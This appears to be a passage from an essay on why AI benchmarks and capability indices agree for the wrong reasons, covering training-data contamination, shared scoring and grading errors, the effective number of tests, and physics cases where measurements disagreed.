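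Users can also notice changes that don't appear in the measures. Lewis thinks AI agents have already transformed programming, and some developers told him they no longer write code by hand, but METR's trend shows no break at that time. He suggests that earlier models may already have been good enough, and that tools and habits took time to adapt. If so, productivity could jump without a jump in capability, and a comparison of the two would need to allow for the delay.

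Lewis considers economic figures the least bad summary of AI's progress, because a dollar has a clear meaning and people care about wages and jobs. These figures also conflict, since AI companies' revenue and investment have grown roughly exponentially while effects on employment remain hard to detect. A trend measured in dollars is not necessarily safe to extrapolate either. One commenter on his essay noted that Anthropic's revenue, at its current growth rate, would equal the rest of the world's economic output in about three years.

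## Shared sources of error that make AI measures agree

A test's error is the difference between a model's score and the score its ability alone would have earned. If several tests have errors that favour the same models, they will agree on a wrong ranking. A shared error may also explain why the Epoch Capabilities Index and METR's time horizons both show progress speeding up in 2024, since both began to test more reasoning at about that time.

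### Questions that models met in training

Much of the text that companies train models on comes from the public internet, which also contains many benchmark questions. A company that filters its training data carelessly can therefore raise its models' scores on many public tests at once. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a test in which GPT-5 probed three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for knowledge of the benchmark's tasks. All three reproduced original bug fixes or details of the task descriptions. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only a task's identification number.

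Filters for removing test questions from training data mostly work by matching text, so they miss reworded questions. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the training data of Olmo 3, which is public. They found at least one reworded version of every problem in MBPP, a set of short programming exercises, and of 76% of the contest problems in CodeForces. No single filter they tried removed more than 6.5% of these duplicates.

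They then trained Olmo 3 on reworded versions of half the questions in a test. On MuSR, which tests reasoning about stories, accuracy on the other half rose from 66% to between 86% and 88%, while accuracy on a related test stayed at about 28%, close to guessing. An error like this, which affects only one test, makes the tests disagree. Training on MBPP, a set of programming exercises, also raised accuracy on HumanEval, a separate set, from 55% to 67%. That gain is a little over two standard errors, and some of it may be a real improvement in programming. To the extent that it isn't, a model trained on MBPP problems will score higher on both tests than its ability warrants.

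### Tuning to the same benchmarks

Companies can also raise several scores at once without training on any test question, by publishing only the best of many variants, as some did on Chatbot Arena. Suppose a company tests ten equally good versions of a model on four public benchmarks with unrelated random errors, and releases the version with the best average. The average of four errors has half the standard deviation of a single error. The best of ten such averages is expected to be 1.54 of these smaller standard deviations too high, so each of the four scores is on average about 0.77 standard errors too high. The selection therefore gives the benchmarks a shared error, and if only some companies do this, their models move up on all four.

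Tuning to a benchmark does not always have a large effect. After years of development against ImageNet, image-recognition programs ranked in almost the same order on new pictures as on the original test set.

### Copied questions and copied designs

*Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of language model benchmarks, counts 38.2% of them as reusing data from earlier benchmarks or human exams.

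Test suites seem to share few questions word for word. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) lists 285 pairs of nearly identical questions across its English benchmarks, including about 80 that are in both MATH and MMLU. If two tests with n₁ and n₂ questions have m in common, their sampling errors have a correlation of about m/√(n₁n₂). For MMLU's 14,042 questions and the 5,000 in MATH's test set, this is only about 0.01. Overlap matters more when a new suite keeps most of its predecessor's tasks, as METR's second suite did.

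Copying another benchmark's design can do more harm than copying its questions. SWE-bench Verified takes bug reports from open-source projects and checks a model's fix with tests from those projects. Engineers reviewed 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 did not solve reliably, and OpenAI reports serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Some tests required details that were missing from the task description, such as a specific function name.

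OpenAI advised developers to switch to SWE-Bench Pro, which takes its tasks from the history of software projects in much the same way as the older benchmark. OpenAI withdrew that advice in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* after estimating that about 30% of the newer benchmark's tasks were broken, often for the same reasons as tasks in the older one. A model that remembers the original code can fill in details the tasks leave out, so it may outrank an equally able model that doesn't remember the code on both benchmarks.

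### Keeping the questions that separate current models

Benchmark authors often drop questions that do not distinguish between models. *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (2026) recommends removing questions whose estimated discrimination is zero. This saves money, but it can preserve an old ranking. If authors keep the questions on which supposedly strong models beat supposedly weak ones, they will discard questions that rank the models differently. Two tests built this way will agree partly because both had to match the same earlier ranking.

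Other benchmarks are built from questions that current models get wrong. HellaSwag, for example, uses computer-generated false endings that fooled trained models. This puts models similar to the fooled ones at a disadvantage on every test that uses the same filter. No one seems to have measured how much either practice raises agreement. Researchers could do so by building two benchmarks from one pool of questions, one by screening and the other by random selection.

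### One operator's software

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) gives every model the same agent software on SWE-Bench Pro, so that no company benefits from its own tools. CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* mentions that staff found and fixed several faults in the underlying framework during their first large runs. An unnoticed fault can affect every test run with the same framework.

A single scoring rule can change a model's score substantially. When a model's reply contains no clear option letter, the software can either choose the nearest option or record no answer. *Same Outputs, Different Scores* (2026) compares these rules on identical replies to a multiple-choice benchmark. Llama-3.2-11B scored 74% under the first rule and 52% under the second, and Pixtral-12B scored 66% and 44%. Three models that always gave a clear letter scored the same under both. If an operator uses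 the first rule on ten tests, models that often give no clear letter will benefit on all ten. In this way, a shared scoring format can make tests of different abilities agree.

### Models that make the same mistakes

Models share an error when they give the same wrong answer to the same question. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined over 350 models. Among the 71 models from the HELM leaderboard, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average. Random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%. Among 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

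Tempting wrong answers could explain much of the agreement between models that miss the same question. Suppose three-quarters of the models that miss a question choose one wrong option, and the rest split evenly between the other two. Two such models will agree 0.75² + 2 × 0.125² = 59% of the time, even if they are unrelated. A mistake in the answer key would have a similar effect, because good models would agree on the right answer and be marked wrong. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) identifies 160 questions in the benchmark MMLU-Pro that all 37 models missed, sometimes with the same answer. Finding out whether the models or the key were wrong would require checking those questions.

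Larger and more accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often. In the HELM regression by Kim and colleagues, two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average did so 13.5 percentage points more often than two average models. Coming from the same company added only 2.2 points.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes. Their measure of similarity subtracts the agreement expected from two models' accuracies. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. Harder questions raised the similarity only slightly, so difficulty does not seem to be the main reason for the trend.

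Shared mistakes make a vote among models less useful. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions and the best single model on 90.5%, although for 98.4% of questions at least one model had the right answer. However, such mistakes need not distort a ranking, because a question that every model misses lowers all their scores equally.

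### How shared mistakes get into the tests

When a model grades a test, its own mistakes become errors in the scores. Suppose an AI judge has no answer key and accepts every right answer, plus any wrong answer it would have given itself. Model A is right on 60% of the questions and gives the same wrong answer as the judge on half of the rest, so it scores 60 + 20 = 80%. Model B is right on 65% and gives the same wrong answer as the judge on a fifth of the rest, so it scores 65 + 7 = 72%. Every test graded by this judge, or by another that makes the same mistakes, will rank A above B even though B is right more often.

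Goel and colleagues had nine AI judges mark answers from 39 models without an answer key. One of the judges, Qwen2.5-72B, accepted 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%). After adjusting for accuracy, they still found correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 between a model's marks and its similarity to the judge. The correlation appeared with all nine judges, but it doesn't prove that similarity caused the higher marks.

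Several judges can still make the same errors. *CARE* (2026) treats length and formality as hidden influences that can sway many judges at once. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examines 92 errors by a specialised grading model on a health benchmark. Three language models repeated those errors in 55.8% of their verdicts, about twice the 27.5% expected if their errors were independent.

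Choosing judges from different companies may help little. If two judges accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have a correlation of c, both accept a false claim with probability

p₁p₂ + c√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

If two measures each accept 20% of false claims, they both accept the same false claim 4% of the time when the correlation between their errors is 0, 8.2% when it is 0.26 and 9.8% when it is 0.36. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, measured this effect by reading verdicts from the internal activity of 15 open models. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but joint acceptance of false claims fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another way of reading the verdicts, joint acceptance rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

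A model trained on another model's outputs may pick up its errors and style, and then score higher when that model or a related one is the judge. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) argues that such training data can also carry hints about test questions even after developers have removed the questions themselves. The evidence that errors spread this way is mostly indirect. Kim and colleagues found that Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra-X-v3 gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both missed, but knew of no public link between the two models.

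### The effective number of tests

Suppose n tests measure the same ability. Each has an error with variance σ², and the errors of any two tests have a correlation of ρ across models. The variance of the average error is the sum of n variances and n(n − 1) covariances, divided by n²:

[nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ²] / n² = σ²[1 + (n − 1)ρ] / n.

The average of m tests with unrelated errors has an error variance of σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent tests:

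m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

Twelve tests with ρ = 0.5 count as 12/6.5, or about 1.8, independent tests. Adding more tests with the same correlation cannot raise this number above 1/ρ, which is 2.

| Correlation of errors, ρ | 3 tests | 12 tests | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 12 | None |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 5.7 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 1.9 | 2.8 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

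In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied the formula to nine AI judges from seven companies. The judges decided how pairs of sentences relate logically, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine counted as only 2.2 independent ones. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time.

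The same arithmetic applies to questions within one test. If the errors on 1,000 questions have an average correlation of 0.01, the test is only as precise as one with about 91 independent questions. *Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks* (Siska, Marazopoulou and colleagues, 2024) showed that models' results on different questions are correlated, partly because some questions expose the same weaknesses. In the preprint version, weighting questions to account for this moved some models by up to five places in the ranking.

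The effective number describes the precision of an average, not the chance that every test misleads at once. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) compares 67 models and finds that correlations between pairs can understate how often all of them fail together. On open-ended mathematics, code and science questions, joint failures were 2.5 to 8.3 times as frequent as the correlations implied.

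### Why the scores do not reveal ρ

A high correlation between scores can come from ability or from shared error. If ability has a variance of τ² and is unrelated to the errors, the correlation between two tests' scores is

r = (τ² + ρσ²) / (τ² + σ²).

The median correlation between Epoch AI's benchmarks was 0.73. Very different values of ρ can produce that figure:

| Variance from ability, τ² | Variance from error, σ² | ρ | r | Effective number of 12 tests |
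|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.73 | 0.27 | 0 | 0.73 | 12 |
| 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.5 | 0.73 | 1.8 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 1.3 |

In the last row, the tests do not measure the ability at all. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) proves the general point that disagreement between AI judges cannot reveal an error they all share. If any quantity is added to the true quality of each answer and subtracted from every judge's error, all the scores stay the same, and so does the disagreement between the judges.

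Counting how many separate things a suite measures does not show whether its tests share errors. Sha and Zhao (2026), in *BenchScope*, calculate that the six scores on the Open LLM Leaderboard behave like about 1.7 separate measurements. Their method measures how much the scores overlap, so six tests of the same ability would count as one measurement even if none of them had any errors.

### Designs that could estimate ρ

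Estimating ρ requires information from outside the scores, and each study design captures only the kinds of error it varies. To estimate shared error from familiarity, researchers could pair several public tests with private ones of the same content, format and difficulty. A model's public score minus its private score estimates how much the model gained from familiarity. If the models that gain most on one test also gain most on the others, the tests share this error. GSM1k, a set of new arithmetic questions, provided a public-private comparison for a single test.

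Comparing tests written by separate teams would reveal errors that come from the way people build tests. Two teams could each write a mathematics test and a programming test from the same descriptions, without seeing each other's work. If one team's mathematics and programming tests agree with each other better than the two teams' mathematics tests do, authorship probably contributes to the agreement between that team's tests. This is Campbell and Fiske's design, with authors in place of methods.

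To study grading errors, researchers could have people, programs and several AI judges mark the same answers. Afrin and Shihab show that when all the judges are compared with a single reference mark, any noise in that mark looks like an error they share. They recommend two references with unrelated errors, such as a program that checks answers and a separate judge. Researchers would measure one judge's errors against the first reference and another judge's against the second, so that noise in the references adds nothing to the covariance between the two sets of errors.

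Some shared errors can be detected without reference answers. Gorbett and colleagues ask model judges about pairs of opposite claims, such as that 61 is smaller than 72 and that it is larger. If two judges each accept both claims, they must share an error. With a correction for the models' tendency to answer yes, this check detected 30% to 78% of the shared errors in the models' written verdicts, depending on the dataset. It misses cases in which both judges accept only the false claim.

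Researchers could create a known difference in ability by training versions of one model on less and less material about a subject, then check whether every test ranks the versions correctly. Next, they could train some of the weaker versions on a test's format or a judge's preferred style, without teaching them the subject. Any rise in score would then be error, and a rise on several tests at once would be shared error. The main difficulty is ensuring that the extra training teaches no real skill. The gain on HumanEval after training on MBPP problems is hard to interpret for the same reason.

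## How physics has dealt with measurements that disagree

An error that several measurements share can stay hidden while they agree, but an error in only one of them makes the results conflict, which gives researchers something to investigate. Physicists have a numerical rule for deciding when results conflict, and more than a century of experience with such conflicts. Some ended when somebody found a mistake, some ended when the methods turned out to measure different things, and others have lasted for decades.

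### Uncertainty budgets and the Birge ratio

Whether two results conflict depends on how large their errors could be. Physicists therefore publish a value together with an uncertainty budget, which lists every known effect that could have shifted the result and estimates the size of each. If the effects are unrelated, the total standard uncertainty is

u = √(u₁² + u₂² + u₃² + …).

Taking more data reduces some of these terms but not others, such as the term for a badly calibrated detector.

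The lifetime of the neutron is a good example. Outside an atomic nucleus, a neutron lasts about 15 minutes on average before it decays into a proton, an electron and an antineutrino. In a beam experiment, physicists send neutrons through a trap that collects the protons from these decays, then compare the number of protons with the number of neutrons passing through. The most precise result of this kind, from 2013, was 887.7 seconds, with a statistical uncertainty of 1.2 seconds and a systematic uncertainty of 1.9 seconds, which combine to √(1.2² + 1.9²), or 2.2 seconds. Particle Data Group's *n MEAN LIFE*, a list of published values, notes that the researchers had improved their measurement of the density of neutrons in the beam, previously the largest source of systematic uncertainty. This cut the uncertainty from that source to a fifth of its previous size and raised the measured lifetime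 by 1.4 seconds.

In a bottle experiment, physicists trap very slow neutrons and count how many remain after different times. CERN Courier's *The beam–bottle debate at PSI* (2026) gives the most precise averages for the neutron lifetime as 888.1 ± 2.0 seconds from beam experiments and 877.8 ± 0.3 seconds from magnetic bottles.

The Birge ratio, which takes its name from the physicist Raymond Birge, compares the scatter of such results with their stated uncertainties. Each result xᵢ has an uncertainty uᵢ and gets a weight of 1/uᵢ² in the average x̄. For n results,

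χ² = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²/uᵢ² and R = √(χ²/(n − 1)).

If the uncertainties are right, χ² is n − 1 on average and R is close to 1. A much larger R means the results differ by more than their uncertainties explain.

For the neutron, the weights are 1/2.0² = 0.25 and 1/0.3² = 11.1, so the average is 878.0 seconds, close to the bottle value. χ² is 25.9, nearly all of it from the beam result. Since n − 1 = 1, R is √25.9, or 5.1. With only two results, R is the gap divided by the combined uncertainty, 10.3/√(2.0² + 0.3²). Normally distributed errors of the stated size would produce a gap this large about once in three million tries.

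Physicists often multiply every uncertainty by R, which here leaves the average at 878.0 seconds but increases its uncertainty from 0.3 to 1.5 seconds. According to *Shades of Dark Uncertainty and Consensus Value for the Newtonian Constant* (2019), the Particle Data Group and CODATA, the committee that recommends values for the physical constants, do this routinely. It makes the results compatible by construction but does not explain why they disagreed, and it increases the uncertainties of careful and careless laboratories by the same factor. *Guide for atomic and particle physicists to CODATA's recommended values* (2007) describes the alternative of removing doubtful results, and says that the choice depends on the physics.

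For the neutron lifetime, the Particle Data Group both leaves the beam result out of its average and multiplies the uncertainty from eight bottle experiments by 1.8, because those experiments also disagree with each other. About half of their χ² comes from one 2018 result of 881.5 ± 0.9 seconds.

### Stated uncertainties are often too small

In 1986 Max Henrion and Baruch Fischhoff checked how well physicists had estimated their own errors. The blog Overcoming Bias summarises their figures. Of 306 estimates of particle properties, 7% had errors larger than their 98% confidence intervals allowed, when only 2% should have. In seven other groups of 14 to 40 estimates, the share with errors this large ranged from 7% to 57%, with a median of 14%.

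*Not Normal* (Bailey, 2016) found a similar result in a much larger check, which compared 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities in physics, medicine and other fields. Two measurements differed by more than five times their combined uncertainty in 7.8% of comparisons for physical constants, 6.2% of official comparisons between national standards laboratories and 2.4% of comparisons in particle physics. Normally distributed errors would produce such a difference less than once in a million comparisons.

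The lower figure in particle physics does not necessarily mean that its error estimates are better. Particle physicists usually know the earlier values, while the laboratories in an official comparison do not know each other's results. People who know what to expect may check a surprising result more carefully than an expected one, which would reduce the number of large disagreements whether or not the results were right. For example, measurements of the speed of light between 1935 and 1941 settled on a value 17 km/s below the modern one.

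The uncertainties are small partly because of how physicists have estimated them. Youden (1961), in *Systematic errors in physical constants*, noted that laboratories often based their stated error on repeated observations under carefully controlled conditions. These show how much readings from one apparatus vary, but every reading is affected by that apparatus's faults. Other sources of error are hard to foresee. Bailey recalls that physicists at CERN's LEP collider spent years measuring the mass of a particle called the Z boson before they discovered that stray currents from local electric trains were disturbing their magnets.

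A Birge ratio of 2 or 3 is therefore most likely a sign that somebody has left something out of a budget.

### A wrong constant in Millikan's experiment

Between about 1907 and 1917, Robert Millikan measured the charge of the electron by watching charged oil drops fall and rise between two metal plates. His calculation used the viscosity of air, η. A drop of radius r falls at a steady speed v₁ when its weight, which is proportional to r³, equals the drag 6πηrv₁, so r is proportional to √η. An electric field then lifts the drop at speed v₂, and the electric force equals 6πηr(v₁ + v₂). The calculated charge is therefore proportional to η × √η, or η^1.5, and a viscosity that is 0.4% too low makes it 0.6% too low.

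Measuring more drops could not reveal this error, because every calculation used the same value of η. In *On the Elementary Electrical Charge and the Avogadro Constant* (1913), Millikan reasoned that because his drops agreed so closely, any serious error had to be in the constants of the formula, and he described a programme to measure those constants again.

His final value was 4.774 ± 0.002, in units of 10⁻¹⁰ electrostatic units. In the 1930s a different route gave 4.8021 ± 0.0009, as NIST's *Introduction to the constants for nonexperts* recounts. It started from Avogadro's number, N, which physicists could now get from a crystal. X-rays show that rock salt consists of cubes with sides of d = 5.64 × 10⁻⁸ cm, each containing four pairs of sodium and chlorine atoms. A mole of salt weighs 58.44 grams and its density is 2.165 g/cm³, so

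N = 4 × 58.44/(2.165 × d³) ≈ 6.02 × 10²³.

Passing a current through a solution shows how much charge it takes to deposit a mole of silver. Dividing that charge by Avogadro's number, N, gives the charge of one electron without using oil drops or moving air.

Millikan's value for the electron's charge differed from the X-ray value by 0.6%, which was 12.8 times their combined uncertainty. Physicists traced the gap to the value Millikan used for the viscosity of air, which came almost entirely from one of his students, who had made a subtle experimental error. With the correct viscosity, Millikan's data gave the X-ray value. This is strong evidence that they had found the right mistake, because the correction had to account for the size of the gap as well as its direction.

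X-ray measurements did not reveal the error immediately. *Measurements of the electron charge over time* (2021) lists an X-ray result from 1928 of 1.5924 ± 0.0023 × 10⁻¹⁹ coulombs, almost identical to Millikan's 1.5920 and about four times its stated uncertainty below the modern 1.6022. In 1928, then, two very different methods agreed on a wrong value. The physicist Richard Feynman later said that Millikan's successors had looked for faults in results far above his and had been less strict with results close to it. The list only partly supports him, since X-ray results were near the modern value from 1931 on.

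### The size of the proton

In 2010 physicists in Switzerland measured the radius of the proton with muons, which are like electrons but about 200 times as heavy. They replaced the electron in hydrogen with a muon and used a laser to find the energy needed to move the muon between two energy levels. The proton's size shifts these levels slightly. The shift grows with the cube of the orbiting particle's mass, so it is about 8 million times as large for a muon as for an electron.

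The result was a proton radius of 0.8418 ± 0.0007 femtometres (10⁻¹⁵ m), while CODATA's value, based on measurements with electrons, was 0.8758 ± 0.0077. *The Proton Radius Puzzle* (Miller, 2026) puts the gap at 4.4 standard deviations. The physicists had first tuned their laser to the frequency that the larger radius implied and found no signal.

For a while, it seemed possible that both values were right. In the Standard Model, the accepted theory of particles, muons and electrons interact with protons in the same way apart from the effects of their mass. If this were false, the two kinds of hydrogen could have given different apparent radii. Theorists proposed new particles to explain the difference, but experimenters have not found any.

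Better measurements of ordinary hydrogen have since favoured the smaller radius. Maisenbacher, Wirthl and colleagues (2026), in *Sub-part-per-trillion test of the Standard Model with atomic hydrogen*, obtained 0.8406 ± 0.0015. They also used the muonic radius to predict that their hydrogen atoms would absorb light at 730,690,248,610.79 ± 0.23 kHz, and they measured 730,690,248,610.79 ± 0.48 kHz.

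Miller considers the puzzle solved and blames part of it on overconfidence. The old uncertainty of 0.0077 assumed that 15 measurements were independent, but most of them relied on the same precisely known frequency. The three that did not use it gave 0.868 ± 0.022, which is only 1.2 standard deviations from the muonic value. However, Maisenbacher and colleagues report that this shared frequency causes correlations below 0.05 among the recent measurements. The old measurements probably shared other errors or had several separate ones.

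The newer results do not fully agree either. For the seven in Miller's table, χ² is 22.4 and the Birge ratio is √(22.4/6), or 1.9. Nearly three-quarters of that χ² comes from a 2018 result of 0.877 and a 2022 result of 0.858. Widening the uncertainty of the average to allow for this disagreement gives 0.843 ± 0.002. That is still compatible with the muonic value and far from the old one, so the radius is much better established than the reasons for the errors.

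### Missing protons or missing neutrons

Both values for the neutron's lifetime could also be right. A bottle experiment counts all the neutrons that disappear, whereas a beam experiment counts only decays that produce a proton. In 2018 Fornal and Grinstein proposed that some neutrons decay into unknown dark particles instead. If a fraction B of decays produces protons, the beam lifetime is the true lifetime divided by B. The two averages then give B = 877.8/888.1 = 0.988, so about 1.2% of decays would produce dark particles instead of protons.

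If a fault in the beam experiments lost 1.2% of the protons, it would produce the same number. *Detection of molecular hydrogen in a neutron beam lifetime experiment* (2025) investigates one possible cause, residual gas that could neutralise some protons before the detector counts them.

Other evidence favours an experimental fault over dark decays. *Bulk viscosity from neutron decays to dark baryons in neutron star matter* (2025) explains that theorists can calculate the lifetime from another measured property of the neutron. When the calculation uses measurements of that property made since 2002, it matches the bottle value too closely to allow a 1% dark decay. A beam experiment at J-PARC in Japan, which detects electrons instead of protons, also found a lifetime near the bottle value. *Fundamental Nuclear and Particle Physics At Neutron Sources* (2025) reports the result as 877.2 seconds,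 with a total uncertainty of about 4 seconds. Dark decays would produce no electrons, so they should have made this value too long as well.

Astronomy provides a less precise check. The longer neutrons live, the more of them survived the first minutes after the Big Bang to form helium. *Big Bang For Your Helium Buck* (2026) derives a lifetime of 873.0 ± 6.3 seconds from the amount of helium in the universe, which is 2.4 standard deviations below the proton-counting beam value. That beam value now looks wrong, but the conflict remains unresolved because nobody has found the mistake.

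### The gravitational constant

Physicists have measured G, the constant that sets the strength of gravity, for over 225 years. It has the largest relative uncertainty of any constant CODATA recommends, 22 parts per million, according to *Space-Based Lock-In Determination of Newton's Gravitational Constant* (2026). For the 16 results behind the recommended value, Kumar (2026), in *Covariance scaling and a dual-mode torque diagnostic*, calculates a χ² of 195.7 and a Birge ratio of 3.6, which means the results scatter about 3.6 times as much as their stated uncertainties predict. CODATA multiplies all the uncertainties by 3.9, which brings every result within two expanded uncertainties of the recommended value.

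NIST, the American standards institute, tried to resolve the disagreement over the gravitational constant by repeating one of the experiments. Stephan Schlamminger's team rebuilt a measurement from the International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM) in France, in which heavy cylinders attract lighter ones and twist the thin metal ribbon that holds them. To avoid steering the result towards the French value, Schlamminger had a colleague subtract a secret number from some of the mass values. He learned the number in July 2024. The result, which NIST announced in April 2026, was 235 parts per million below the French one, a gap more than ten times the uncertainty of the recommended value.

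Kumar found a clue in the new data. The team measured G in two ways: from how far the ribbon twisted and from the voltage needed to hold it still. The twist method gave a value 57 parts per million higher than the voltage method with copper cylinders and 150 higher with sapphire. A constant stray torque of about 1.9 piconewton-metres fits these differences much better than a proportional calibration error, which would have made them equal. The gravitational torque was 31,190 piconewton-metres for copper and 13,980 for sapphire, so the stray torque would add 61 and 137 parts per million respectively. The source of such a torque is unknown, and it has not explained the gap between the French and American results. CODATA's next recommended values are due in early 2027, according to its *Mission and objectives*.

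### Thermometers that agreed only on order

The philosopher Hasok Chang describes an older disagreement in *Inventing Temperature* (2004). Thermometer makers marked 0° at the freezing point of water and 100° at its boiling point, then divided the distance between the marks evenly. Mercury and alcohol thermometers always agreed on which of two baths was warmer, but not on how much warmer.

| Mercury | Alcohol |
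|---|---|
| 0° | 0° |
| 25° | 22° |
| 50° | 44° |
| 75° | 70° |
| 100° | 100° |

Mercury and alcohol thermometers rank temperatures in the same order, so their rank correlation is 1, but the step from 25° to 50° on the mercury scale is 22° on the alcohol scale, and the step from 50° to 75° is 26°. To find out which liquid expands evenly with temperature, people needed to know the temperature, and for that they needed a thermometer they could already trust.

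In the 1840s the French physicist Victor Regnault tested thermometers without assuming any theory of heat. He argued that thermometers of a good type should at least agree with one another, so he compared instruments of the same type that differed in construction. Mercury thermometers made with two kinds of glass disagreed by about six degrees near 350°. Air thermometers agreed closely even when he filled them with air at different pressures. These results ruled out mercury as a standard for precise work at high temperatures, but they did not prove that air expands evenly.

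William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, supplied the missing theory. From 1848 he worked out a definition of temperature that did not depend on any particular substance. In its later form, the definition uses an ideal heat engine that takes in heat Q₁ at temperature T₁ and gives out heat Q₂ at temperature T₂, and sets T₁/T₂ = Q₁/Q₂. He and James Joule then forced gases through a porous plug and measured the small change in temperature. This showed how far real gases depart from an ideal one, so physicists could correct the air thermometer. An alcohol thermometer with evenly spaced marks had accurately measured the expansion of alcohol, which is a different quantity from temperature.

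### Conditions for a new kilogram

Until 2019 the kilogram was defined as the mass of a metal cylinder near Paris. The new definition fixes the value of the Planck constant, h, a basic constant of quantum physics. To choose that value, metrologists had to measure h in terms of the old kilogram, and they had two very different ways to do it.

A Kibble balance, formerly called a watt balance, holds up a mass m with the magnetic force on a coil. If B is the magnetic field, L the length of wire in the coil and I the current, then mg = BLI. Moving the coil through the same field at speed v produces a voltage U = BLv. Combining the equations removes B and L, which are hard to measure, and gives m = UI/(gv). Quantum standards for voltage and resistance connect U and I to the Planck constant h.

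The other method counts the atoms in a nearly perfect sphere of silicon, a far more precise version of the counting that Perrin began. Physicists use X-rays to measure the side d of the crystal's repeating cube, which contains eight atoms, so a sphere of volume V has 8V/d³ atoms. Multiplying that number by the mass of one atom, which they know in terms of h, gives the mass of the sphere.

In CCM (2005), the Consultative Committee for Mass required that there be no significant unresolved discrepancies between independent experiments before any redefinition. CCM (2013) set out more exact conditions:

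1. At least three independent experiments, including both Kibble balances and silicon spheres, give consistent values of h with relative uncertainties of at most 5 parts in 10⁸.
2. At least one of them has an uncertainty of at most 2 parts in 10⁸.
3. Laboratories have compared the mass standards in these experiments as directly as possible with the old prototype.
4. They have validated the procedures for using the new definition.

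The committee declared the conditions met in CCM (2017), but its list no longer contained the word "consistent". It acknowledged that the most recent precise results failed the chi-squared test, but went ahead because it expected the uncertainty in h to be small enough for even the most demanding uses. Stock and Davidson (2026) state in *Report on the Calculation of the CCM Consensus Value for the Kilogram* that the eight results differed by up to four standard uncertainties. *Model selection in the average of inconsistent data* (2020) gives a Birge ratio of 2.3 for a set of 17 values.

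The laboratories met the precision targets, but their results were not as consistent as the committee had asked. The committee openly let the redefinition proceed anyway, and planned for laboratories to keep comparing their results and for everyone to use a consensus value until the results agreed well enough. BIPM's *Third Consensus Value of the Kilogram to be Implemented* (2026) gives the version in force since March 2026, under which the old prototype has a mass of 1 kg minus 12 micrograms (µg), with an uncertainty of 20 µg.

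The laboratories now agree better. If their errors are unrelated, the results that Stock and Davidson list give Birge ratios of 0.9, 1.1 and 0.8 for the comparisons of 2019, 2021 and 2024. But the ratio can be near 1 even when the most precise laboratories disagree, because laboratories with large uncertainties add little to χ² but still count towards n. In 2021 the two most precise experiments, Canada's Kibble balance and Germany's silicon spheres, differed by 50 µg, or 2.8 combined uncertainties. By 2024 the difference had fallen to 28 µg, or 1.5 combined uncertainties.

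The committee has also agreed on when to stop using the consensus value. According to BIPM, at least five experiments must be consistent with the reference value in two consecutive comparisons, each with an uncertainty of at most 40 parts in 10⁹. At least three must reach 20 parts in 10⁹, and the experiments must use at least two independent methods. In 2021 only four laboratories had uncertainties that small.

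### Three outcomes and their counterparts in AI

| Disagreement | Birge ratio | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Electron charge: oil drops and X-rays | 12.8 | Hidden error in one method |
| Proton radius: electrons and muons, 2010 | 4.4 | Hidden errors in the older electron results |
| Temperature: mercury and alcohol | – | Different quantities under one name |
| Neutron lifetime: beams and bottles | 5.1 | Unresolved |
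| Gravitational constant: 16 results | 3.6 | Unresolved |

The size of the ratio does not predict the outcome. Physicists have had to find the cause of each disagreement separately, usually by changing one suspected condition or measuring again with a method that did not depend on it.

The AIME 2024 results resemble Millikan's case. Scores on the contest fell by 14 points when researchers changed the numbers in the problems, and the hidden error was probably familiarity with the original problems. An uncertainty budget would have listed this error from the start, but AI evaluators seldom publish more than a sampling error. For a model with the original average score of 84.5% on the 30 questions, the sampling error is √(0.845 × 0.155/30), or 6.6 percentage points, about half the size of the drop.

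Capability indices and time horizons are more like the two thermometers, because they rank models alike but disagree on the shape of progress. Epoch AI fixes its index at two points, as the thermometer makers did. AI evaluation does not yet have an equivalent of Kelvin's theory, which defined equal steps in temperature and predicted how far a real instrument would depart from them. Evaluators could still apply Regnault's test without such a theory. They could build two indices with the same formula from separate sets of benchmarks, scale them so that two chosen models get the same scores on both, and check whether the indices agree on the distances between the other models.

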